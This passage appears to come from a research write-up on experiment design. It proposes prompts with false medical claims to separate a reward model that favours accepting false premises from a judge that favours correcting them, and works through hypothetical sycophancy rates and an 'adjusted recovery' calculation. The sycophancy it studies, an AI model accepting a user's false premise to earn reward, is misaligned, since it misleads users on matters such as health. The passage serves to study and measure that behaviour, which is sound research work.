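In that case, the tester looks for prompts on which the reward model gives a higher score to the answer that accepts a false premise, while the judge with the generic rubric gives a higher score to the one that corrects it. Prompts containing false medical claims might work. The tester then trains the original, explanation and generic arms on these prompts, three times each. On new prompts of the same kind, the base model might accept 20% of the false premises, the original model 42% and the generic model 12%, because the judge's scores now discourage sycophancy.

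If the model trained on the explanation accepts 39%, adjusted recovery is (39 − 12)/(42 − 12), or 0.90, and the judge must have followed the explanation against its own preferences. If it accepts 15%, adjusted recovery is 0.10, and the earlier 38% came mostly from the judge. These outcomes are 24 points apart, whereas the case for the explanation in the first experiment depended on a 3-point difference, which would have taken about 16 runs per arm to detect.
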